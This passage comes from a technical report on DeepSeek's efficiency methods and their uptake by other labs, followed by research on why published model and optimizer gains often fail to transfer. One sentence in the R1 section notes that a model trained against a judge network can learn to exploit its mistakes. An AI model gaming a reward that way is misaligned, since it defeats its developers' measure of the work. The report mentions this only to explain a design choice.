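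Whether that is a good trade depends on the chip. StepFun estimated the cost of attention on four chips available in China for DeepSeek-V3 and for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which uses grouped-query attention. With the cache stored at one byte per number, V3 does 512 operations for each byte it reads and Qwen3 does 32. The table gives the cost per million tokens written, with 32,000 tokens of earlier text.

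| Chip | Operations possible per byte read | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 591 | $0.197 | $0.527 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 175 | $0.407 | $0.376 |
| Nvidia A800 | 156 | $0.409 | $0.338 |
| Nvidia H20 | 74 | $0.460 | $0.185 |

On the H800, which DeepSeek uses, latent attention costs less than half as much. On the H20, which has fast memory but slow computation, it costs two and a half times as much. These figures come from StepFun, which was promoting a rival design, and they are theoretical costs for chips running at full speed, for two models that also differ in size. But Zhipu's engineers made a similar complaint, writing that DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads to suit the H800 and that the choice was wrong for other hardware. In GLM-5 they cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduced the arithmetic without hurting test scores.

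This is a good reason for a company with H20s not to use latent attention, but a poor one for most American labs. According to the figures in these papers, the H100 has the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed as the H800, so the method suits the H100 well.

Even on the H100, latent attention leaves almost none of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a process that takes little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once. The chip then uses each byte it reads for several queries, which takes more arithmetic. Grouped-query attention leaves plenty of capacity for this, so a lab that already relies on speculative decoding would gain less by switching to latent attention.

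#### Splitting a model across GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs at once, often with each GPU handling some of the attention heads. With eight groups and eight GPUs, each GPU stores the key and value of one group, or 256 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention can't divide its cache this way because every head uses the whole latent, so each GPU has to store all 576 numbers.

The advantage in memory therefore shrinks as the number of GPUs grows:

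| GPUs sharing the heads | Grouped-query, numbers per GPU | Latent, numbers per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 576 |
| 4 | 512 | 576 |
| 8 | 256 | 576 |

A lab can avoid most of the duplication by giving different conversations to different GPUs. DeepSeek generates V3's answers on units of at least 320 GPUs, arranged in 80 sets of four. Each set splits the attention heads among its GPUs and handles its own conversations. This works for a company with enough traffic to keep 320 GPUs busy. A lab whose serving software splits the heads across eight GPUs would have to reorganise that software before seeing any benefit.

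Researchers have also changed the method itself. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao split the latent into two halves, each serving half the heads, so that two GPUs can store one half each. In their small models, this version was at least as good as DeepSeek's and served up to twice as many tokens per second. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) let groups of heads share the reconstruction matrices, so the same weights can run either with compact latents or as ordinary grouped-query attention, whichever suits the hardware. They report a gain of about 50% over standard latent attention when they used the freed memory to serve more conversations at once.

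### Converting existing models

A lab with a finished grouped-query model doesn't have to train a new one from scratch to switch to multi-head latent attention. Ainslie and colleagues made a similar conversion in 2023, turning multi-head models into multi-query ones with additional training that used 5% of the original compute.

Meng, Yao and Zhang proved that latent attention can reproduce any grouped-query model with a cache of the same size, but not the reverse. They first give each head its own copy of the matrix that produces its group's key. Because these copies are identical within a group, the combined matrix factors exactly into one matrix that produces a short vector and another that expands it, as in latent attention. Further training can then make the copies differ, which grouped-query attention would not allow.

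They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. The cache stayed at 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, and the model grew from 7.6 to 7.7 billion weights. After the same training on instructions, the converted model was more accurate than the original, especially in mathematics and coding. The extra weights alone don't seem to explain the improvement. When the researchers added them without the factorization, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 82.11%, against 81.96% for the original.

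The proof leaves out rotary embeddings, which make exact conversion impossible, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains. Practical methods therefore have to approximate. To make the cache smaller, they also have to compress further, which lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B at several levels of compression and compared each version with an unconverted model that had the same additional training. Cutting the cache by 44% lowered the average score on six tests by half a point, and cutting it by 81% lowered the score by almost four points, from 64.1 to 60.4.

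QKNorm, which newer models such as Qwen3 use to keep training stable, is a further obstacle. It rescales every query and key to a standard size. Rescaling a key requires knowing its size, but folding is meant to avoid building the key at all. Wang and colleagues replaced the exact size with an average for each set of keys in each layer. In the layer they examined most closely, the average stayed between 0.82 and 0.83 for texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the approximation is safe.

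Conversion takes little additional training. The most heavily compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B needed 1.2 billion more tokens, a fifteen-thousandth of the number Alibaba used to pretrain the model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Wang and colleagues trained only half a billion of the 30.5 billion weights and left the experts and routers unchanged.

The loss of accuracy is therefore a better reason not to convert an existing model than the compute required, which is not a convincing one. A closed lab that sells its best model on quality would not want to give up three or four points to save memory. These experiments also stop at 30 billion weights, and nobody has published a conversion of a leading closed model. A lab that wanted latent attention would more likely build it into its next model, where it would only have to test the design and rewrite its serving software.

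### Other ways to shrink the cache

Labs also have strong alternatives to latent attention. They can limit attention in some layers to a short window, as OpenAI and Google have done in their open models, or use linear attention, which replaces the cache with a summary of fixed size. They can also combine these methods with latent attention. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, most layers use linear attention and the rest use a version of latent attention, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

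DeepSeek itself has replaced multi-head latent attention in its V4 models. These merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and some layers then read only the entries that seem most relevant. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the cache for a million-token text is about 2% of the size grouped-query attention with eight groups would need, and a tenth of what V3.2 needs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a second version of the same approach. As in the older design, each entry in V4 serves as both key and value, and only 64 of its numbers carry a rotation.

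Latent attention was thus DeepSeek's main way of saving memory for about two years. How quickly a lab adopts a technique matters more when the technique is soon out of date. A closed lab that adopted latent attention in mid-2024 could have had most of the benefit, while one still testing it in 2026 would have done better to look at V4.

DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink value for every attention head, with the same formula as in gpt-oss. DeepSeek's report cites both OpenAI and the university-led work on attention sinks. OpenAI had not used latent attention in gpt-oss, but DeepSeek was using the gpt-oss sink formula within a year of that release.

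## DeepSeek's methods for cheaper training and who took them up

Latent attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run. DeepSeek also published several methods that make models cheaper to train, most of them in its V3 and R1 reports. Closed labs could read about all of these, but outsiders have more trouble detecting a training method than an architectural one, because a training method may leave no trace in the finished model.

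### What DeepSeek's cost figures leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these, on 2,048 GPUs for a little under two months. Extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

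DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and test runs. The experiments in the V3 report give some idea of their size. To test 8-bit training, a new way of balancing experts, and multi-token prediction, DeepSeek trained models of about 16 and 230 billion weights with and without each method, on 0.5 to 1.3 trillion tokens. If compute is proportional to active weights times tokens, and each run was used in only one test, these experiments took roughly a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, and they are only the ones DeepSeek chose to publish. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of making an internal R1 model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

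Training R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is about 5% of the figure for V3, but a developer would need to have V3 already. The R1 figure also excludes preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion weights.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast, but they are much less precise. The format DeepSeek chose has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Its largest value is 448, and its smallest positive value is about 0.002.

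Programs therefore multiply numbers by a scaling factor before converting them to this format. Standard practice is to use one factor for a whole matrix, chosen so that the largest entry becomes 448. A single outlier can then make the other entries too small to represent. If most entries are about 0.001 and one is 1,000, the factor is 0.448, so the ordinary entries become about 0.00045 and round to zero.

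DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. For activations, the vectors that pass between layers, a block is 128 numbers from one token's vector. For weights, it is a square of 128 by 128. In a block whose largest entry is 0.004, the factor is 112,000, and an entry of 0.001 becomes 112, which the format can hold exactly.

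DeepSeek's engineers also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums the products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. Their kernel therefore moves the running sum to more precise 32-bit units after every 128 products. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits, including attention, the router and the master copy of the weights.

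In the tests at both sizes, the training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. The report gives no measured speedup for training as a whole, only the theoretical doubling for matrix multiplication. Square blocks would also have been simpler for the gradients that training sends back through the layers, but a 16-billion-weight model trained that way on about 300 billion tokens diverged. Because the report describes this failure, labs that copy the method can skip the experiment.

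DeepSeek cites Microsoft's FP8-LM, published in October 2023, among the inspirations for its FP8 training, and describes its blocks as highly consistent with the microscaling formats that a hardware consortium had already published. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses one of these formats, MXFP4.

The closed lab Inflection AI announced in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with 8-bit numbers, using about 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. DeepSeek nonetheless describes V3 as the first validation of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Inflection did not publish its method in any detail, so other developers learned little from it beyond the fact that such training was possible. DeepSeek published a working method that they could copy.

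### Overlapping communication with computation

V3 was too large for one GPU, so DeepSeek spread its layers over 16 groups of GPUs, and each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. The GPUs had to send every token to its experts and back, and without special measures this communication would have taken about as much time as the computation.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch of text on its forward pass through the model with another batch on its backward pass, so the GPUs can calculate for one batch while they send data for the other, instead of waiting. DualPipe also feeds batches into the model from both ends at once, which requires two copies of the weights but shortens the time that GPUs at one end sit idle.

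The report compares this idle time with that of two older schedules, 1F1B and ZB1P. Let F be the time for a forward pass through one group of layers, B the time for a backward pass, W the part of B that calculates changes to the weights, and P the time for an overlapped pair. With 16 groups of GPUs, the formulas are

1F1B: 15 × (F + B)

ZB1P: 15 × (F + B − 2W)

DualPipe: 7 × (P + B − 3W)

If F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and P is 3, the idle times are 45, 15 and 14 units. In this case, where overlapping saves no time on the pair itself, DualPipe barely improves on ZB1P. Its main benefit is hiding communication, as DeepSeek's engineers point out. They estimated idle time and memory use but published no controlled comparison of complete training runs, so the actual saving is uncertain.

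Hiding the communication also depended on sending less of it over slow connections. In DeepSeek's cluster, links within a machine were about three times as fast as those between machines, so DeepSeek limited each token to at most four machines. The engineers also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processors for communication. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips in the same machine. A lab with H100s would have faster links within each machine but the same links between machines, so it might need a different arrangement.

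DualPipe also builds on earlier methods. The idea of splitting the backward pass in two came from ZB1P, a method developed at Sea AI Lab in Singapore. Researchers at ETH Zurich had already fed batches in from both ends of the pipeline in a 2021 method called Chimera.

### Balancing experts with an adjustable bias

Spreading experts over many GPUs works well only if each GPU gets a similar amount of work. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other GPUs have to wait for the ones that hold those experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven load to the training loss. This evens out the load, but it also pushes the router away from the experts that would suit a token best.

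V3 relies mainly on a bias instead. For each token, the router gives expert i a score sᵢ, then picks the eight experts with the highest values of

sᵢ + bᵢ

After every training step, the program lowers an expert's bias, bᵢ, by 0.001 if that expert had too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 if it had too few. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. The model still weights their outputs by the original scores.

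Suppose a smaller router picks two of three experts, whose scores are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.59. The first expert has no bias, the second is overloaded and has a bias of −0.01, and the third is underused and has a bias of 0.02. Adding the biases gives 0.80, 0.59 and 0.61, so the token goes to the first and third experts. Their weights in the output are calculated from the original scores and are 0.80/1.39, or 58%, and 0.59/1.39, or 42%.

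When DeepSeek replaced the usual penalty with the bias in a model of 229 billion weights, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 70.7 to 74.5, and the score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

A further experiment suggests that the improvement came from balancing the load over a whole batch of texts, rather than from the bias itself. The usual penalty required an even load within every text, while the bias evens out the load over the batch, so that some experts can specialise in, say, code. DeepSeek also tried a penalty that applied to whole batches. In small models of 1 billion weights, the loss was 2.258 with the usual penalty and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide penalty. Models of 3 billion weights gave the same pattern. A lab that already balanced its experts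 over large batches would probably have gained little from switching to the bias.

The bias was DeepSeek's own idea, which its researchers had described in a separate paper in August 2024, four months before the V3 report.

### Predicting several tokens at once

A language model normally learns to predict only the next token, but V3 also learned to predict the one after that. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the main model reads as far as "sat" and predicts "on". A small additional module takes the main model's vector for "sat", combines it with the vector for the correct next word, "on", and predicts "the". During training, DeepSeek added the module's loss to the main loss with a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1.

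DeepSeek tested this at two sizes and removed the module before measuring, so the models took the same compute to run. At 229 billion weights, HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. At 16 billion weights, all three scores rose. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed at either size. HumanEval, the coding test, has only 164 problems, so the larger model's nine-point gain is a difference of 15 problems.

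The module can also speed up a finished model through speculative decoding, in which it drafts the second token and the main model checks it. V3 accepted 85–90% of these drafts and generated 1.8 times as many tokens per second. This is the clearest measured saving among the V3 methods, although it applies to running the model, not training it.

Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published multi-token prediction in April 2024. In their design, separate parts of the model predict several later tokens in parallel. DeepSeek wrote that this work inspired V3's version, which makes the predictions one after another. V3 came out eight months after the paper, so DeepSeek took at most eight months to adopt the technique.

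### Group relative policy optimization

Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide how much credit each answer deserves. The usual algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out, and gives the main model credit for doing better than that estimate.

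DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it in February 2024, almost a year before R1. The program has the model write a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a math problem and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

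| | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Training makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all eight were correct or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

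The program then adjusts the model to increase

average over i of min(ρᵢ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of giving answer i, divided by the probability when the model wrote that answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a correct answer whose probability rises by half counts as if it had risen by a fifth, so raising it further in the same update brings no additional gain. The last term penalizes moving too far from a reference copy of the model. It uses D = u − log u − 1, where u is the answer's probability under the reference copy divided by its current probability. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

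For the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the upper limit applied only to answers that had become more than 11 times as probable. DeepSeek found that lower limits made the model worse and higher ones risked instability. A lab with only the formula would have had to find such a setting by experiment.

The value model in PPO is usually about as large as the model it helps to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference work on post-training, explains that PPO keeps three sets of weights in memory (the current model, the reference copy and the value model), while GRPO keeps two. For a model as large as V3, each set takes 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and training a network takes several times more memory to hold gradients and other records. The value model is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the end of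 an answer. However, GRPO needs many answers per question; DeepSeek used 64 in its first experiments and 16 for R1.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, by applying reinforcement learning alone to V3. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. DeepSeek avoided using another network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Reinforcement learning worked very well on V3, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from using GRPO instead of PPO, because they compare R1-Zero with a starting point that had no reinforcement learning.

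### What DeepSeek-V4 added

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to its *DeepSeek-V4* model card. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token. It keeps GRPO, the expert bias and, unchanged, V3's multi-token prediction, but it no longer uses latent attention.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a technical summary of the model, describes two kinds of attention layer. One merges the cache entries of every four tokens and reads only the 1,024 most relevant merged entries. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries. For a text of a million tokens, a layer of the first kind holds 250,000 merged entries and reads 0.4% of them, while a layer of the second kind holds about 7,800 and reads them all. Both kinds also read uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens.

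To find the relevant entries, V4 uses a small, separate scoring system called the lightning indexer. It gives each merged entry s the score

Iₛ = Σ wₕ max(0, qₕ · kₛ)

where h runs over the indexer's heads, each with its own query q and weight w. The indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries, but its keys are short and it calculates with 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek introduced this selection method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in V3.2 in September 2025 and applied it to merged entries in V4. With a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2, the *DeepSeek-V4* report estimates. The figure combines several changes, including the use of less precise numbers.

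#### Constrained residual connections

V4 also changes how layers pass information on. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, which engineers call a residual connection. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed hyper-connections, which carry several vectors per token instead of one. With these vectors stacked in a matrix X, a layer F updates them as

X′ = B X + C F(A X)

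A combines the vectors into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the old vectors with one another. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers in a row. If B enlarged the vectors by 10% at each layer, they would be over 300 times as large after 61 layers.

In *mHC* (2025), DeepSeek solves this by allowing only matrices B whose entries are not negative and whose rows and columns each add up to one. Such a matrix can only average the values it is applied to, and it leaves their total unchanged. For example, a matrix with the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns the values 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. To get such a matrix, the program makes all the entries positive, then rescales the columns and the rows in turn, 20 times over. After optimising the code, DeepSeek found that a stage of its overlapped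 training schedule took 6.7% longer with this method.

The *mHC* paper came out in December 2025, four months before V4. Any closed lab could have started testing the idea before DeepSeek had a product that used it.

#### Faster communication, and more borrowing

For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that a GPU can start calculating for one group while data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek reported measured speedups for this method, unlike for DualPipe. When running models in general use, it was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs that do not combine these steps. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips and released the code for Nvidia's.

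V4 depends on other developers' work at least as much as V3 did. Besides hyper-connections and the attention sinks that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI, it uses the Muon optimizer, which independent researchers published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted for large models. In its first few layers, a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts, an idea from a 2021 paper by researchers at Facebook. For post-training, DeepSeek made separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on answers that the single model had written. DeepSeek cites Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, among its sources for that method.

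### Who uses these methods

Outsiders can check a model's released weights for some of these methods, such as the expert bias, which the router needs to run. A developer can remove a multi-token prediction module before release, so OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss with one even though the released weights don't include it. GRPO and overlapped communication leave no recognisable trace in the weights, and 8-bit training leaves no reliable sign, so evidence for these three has to come from documents and software.

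The table lists the best evidence of use outside DeepSeek. The grade is strong if the developer names DeepSeek's method or matches an arbitrary detail of it, moderate if the developer could easily have taken the method from someone else, and weak if people have only studied the method.

| Method | Evidence | Date | Type of developer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit training with small blocks | Nvidia's Transformer Engine library offers the same two block sizes | 2025 | Chip company | Strong |
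| Overlapped communication | Nvidia's Megatron-Core library can use DeepSeek's communication code | 2025 | Chip company | Strong |
| Expert bias | Zhipu AI used it in GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Open-weight | Strong |
| Multi-token prediction | Zhipu AI used it in GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Open-weight | Moderate |
| GRPO | Alibaba used it for Qwen3 | May 2025 | Open-weight | Strong |
| GRPO | Mistral used a modified version for Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Mixed, closed model | Strong |
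| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Zhipu AI used it in GLM-5 | February 2026 | Open-weight | Strong |
| Constrained residual connections | Follow-up research | 2026 | Researchers | Weak |

Open-weight developers quickly adopted DeepSeek's methods. Zhipu released GLM-5, which uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, about five months after DeepSeek introduced the method, and the GLM-5 report uses DeepSeek's name for it. Zhipu's use of multi-token prediction is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's influence because Meta had published the basic idea first, although Zhipu probably learned from both companies.

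Nvidia's engineers considered the methods worth supporting in its libraries, but that support isn't evidence of which customers use them. It does make the methods easier to adopt. A lab that trains with Megatron-Core can turn on the expert bias or multi-token prediction with a setting. Closed labs that maintain their own training software would have to write the code themselves.

GRPO has spread furthest of these methods, partly because it is simple enough for small research groups to use. *DeepSeekMath* made it public in early 2024, but R1 gave people a reason to try it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still describes the version with rewards of 0 and 1, as in the example with eight answers. Other developers have changed parts of it, such as Mistral, which removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

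Researchers have also worked on constrained residual connections. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (November 2026) cites work on replacing DeepSeek's constraint with another and on using the method to adapt already trained models. None of this establishes that another developer has trained a leading model with the method.

#### Meta

Meta is the best-documented case among companies that now keep their strongest models closed. In February 2025, weeks after Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was still digesting DeepSeek's work, Meta researchers published SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software. They used GRPO, and according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the resulting model solved 41.0% of the tasks in a human-verified version of SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. Meta therefore had people who could use GRPO well before it launched Muse Wonder. But SWE-RL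 was a research project, so it does not meet the third condition for adoption, which is use in models that the company sells or trains for its products.

Llama 4 is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's influence. Meta said when it released Llama 4 in April 2025 that it had trained the models with 8-bit numbers. But Meta had finished training a small Llama 4 model by late January, and Microsoft's work on 8-bit training had been public for more than a year. If V3 influenced Meta's 8-bit training at all, it probably came too late to affect the main design.

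Meta has not published a training recipe for Muse Wonder. The weights of Muse Spark Open can show whether that model has an expert bias, but they are not enough to establish how Meta trained either model.

#### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not confirmed using any of DeepSeek's training methods. The strongest evidence from a closed model therefore comes from Mistral, though Mistral publishes the weights of many of its other models. Cursor's Composer 2 is another, indirect case. It builds on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose router follows DeepSeek's design, so Composer 2 presumably contains an expert bias that Cursor's engineers did not need to study.

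The large closed labs had less to gain from some of these methods than open-weight developers. OpenAI had invented PPO and already had a working recipe for reasoning models when R1 came out, so switching to GRPO would have saved it memory without giving it a new ability. Sparse attention is probably more attractive to closed labs, because they also sell models that read very long texts. I expect all three labs have tested it or already had something similar, but their public documents don't show which.

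V4 has not produced better evidence so far. Nvidia offered V4-Pro on its own service as soon as it came out, which required software for the new attention layers but does not show how closed labs train their models. Outside researchers have also run V4 with vLLM, an open program for serving models. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), they let the smaller V4-Flash specify which parts of a text its indexer should scan, and accuracy rose from 79.1% to 82.1%. The paper appeared in September, five months after V4's release, and closed labs can use its improvement as freely as they can use V4 itself.

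## What it costs a lab to use published research

Anyone can read DeepSeek's reports or download FlashAttention for free. But to improve its models with a published technique, a lab needs staff time, compute, and people who understand the technique well enough to judge it.

### Why firms do research in order to learn

*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argued that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave this capacity to learn its name and defined it as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially.

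Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to use outside research depends mostly on what it already knows. They cited a study in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another one, Lisp, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm's own research therefore produces new knowledge and also makes other people's research easier to use. A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may suffer what they called "lockout", falling behind without noticing because nobody there can tell which new results matter.

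Cohen and Levinthal could not measure learning directly, so they tested a prediction about spending. If firms do research to learn, they should spend more on it when there is a lot of useful outside knowledge and it is hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because it is less closely aimed at the firm's problems. They combined research managers' ratings of different fields with spending figures from 1975–77 for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms.

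Business units spent a larger share of their sales on research in industries where basic science was more relevant, and slightly less where applied science was more relevant. Cohen and Levinthal had classed computer science as applied, but its results looked more like those of a basic science. They suggested this was because the field was advancing so fast. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even spent more on research when rivals' knowledge leaked out more easily, perhaps because this knowledge gave them a reason to do more of it.

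This evidence supports the argument only indirectly, because it measures how much firms spent rather than how much they learned. About fifteen years later, Lewin, Massini and Peeters counted more than 1,500 publications citing the idea, but wrote that the routines behind it "remain a black box".

### From a paper to a training run

Closed labs rarely explain how they test outside ideas, but published experiments give a fair idea of the testing a technique needs and how it can fail.

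| Step | What the lab does | What can go wrong | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks a few papers out of many | The reported gain came from a badly tuned comparison | The gain vanishes against the lab's own model |
| Small-scale replication | Trains small models with and without the technique | The gain was luck, or doesn't carry over to real tasks | Repeated runs differ by as much as the gain, or task scores fall |
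| Tests at rising scale | Repeats the comparison with larger models | The gain shrinks, or training becomes unstable | The two models' losses converge, or the numbers blow up partway through |
| Combination | Adds the technique to the current recipe | It overlaps or conflicts with another technique | The total gain is smaller than the separate gains suggest |
| Rewriting | Adapts the code to the lab's chips and software | Extra calculation or communication uses up the gain | Training takes fewer steps but just as much time |

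FlashAttention could skip most of these steps because it doesn't change the model's results. Most techniques do change them.

### How often published gains hold up

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer under the same conditions. The Google team started from a model with 223 million weights, changed one thing at a time and pretrained each version on about 34 billion tokens. They then tested the models on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation.

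Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or did harm. The successful ones tended to be small, to add weights or computing time, or to come from people who had used the same code as the team. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions of them. The six who replied all said the code was correct.

Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which could be unfair to a technique that needs different ones. To check, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. The best configuration lowered the design's loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer reached 2.182 after the same number of steps.

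OpenAI's gpt-oss uses three of the changes that did help: RMSNorm, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts. That suggests the test identified changes of lasting value, though some developers may have adopted them partly because of the paper.

Researchers at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer techniques and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They compared 19 changes with a baseline of 1.2 billion weights, training each model on 23 billion tokens. When they trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, its average score on 12 tests ranged from 48.15% to 48.53%, so a gain of a few tenths of a point could easily be luck.

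Six of the 19 changes seemed to help. But if all 19 were useless, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two were left, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed in a model with 3 billion weights. The team trained it from three different starting points, and the calculation broke down each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

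Loss alone would have been a poor guide to some of the failures. Replacing softmax with a function that treats each position separately raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A lab that looked only at the loss might have kept that change for a larger, more expensive test.

A strict test can also reject a useful technique. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of hyper-connections, the method that DeepSeek adapted for V4, because their code could not support the full design. This version lowered the score by two points at 1.2 billion weights and broke down at 3 billion. DeepSeek's researchers had also found hyper-connections unstable, but they worked out how to fix the problem. Such a fix requires the kind of prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal described.

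### Optimizers said to double training speed

Proposed new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, have a particularly poor record. Adam and its common variant AdamW have been standard for years despite many proposed replacements. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), the researcher Michael Crawshaw calls the papers proposing these replacements a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

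Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW, including several with claimed twofold speedups. They measured speedup by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, so an optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW needs 14 billion has a speedup of 1.4. Their models had 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, and they tuned each optimizer's settings separately.

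None of the optimizers tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, the models trained with them also no longer did better on practical tests than those trained with AdamW. With the largest amount of data, Muon's average score was 66.98 and AdamW's was 67.15.

Many of the earlier claims probably came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues took a recipe that several earlier papers had used for AdamW and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. For a model of about 100 million weights, this made AdamW up to twice as fast. A researcher who tuned a new optimizer but left AdamW on the old setting could therefore have reported a doubling in speed even if the new optimizer was no better than a well-tuned AdamW. Soap, an optimizer whose developers had tuned AdamW separately,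 came closest to matching its claimed speedup, which was 1.4 times.

Stopping a test early to save compute can also mislead, because an optimizer that is ahead halfway through training may finish behind. Even careful studies can disagree. Muon beat Mars in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, but another benchmark from the same period ranked Muon below Mars and one other optimizer. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other researchers processed far fewer tokens per training step, which suited their smaller set of GPUs. A test's result can therefore depend on how much hardware the tester has.

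### Gains that change with scale

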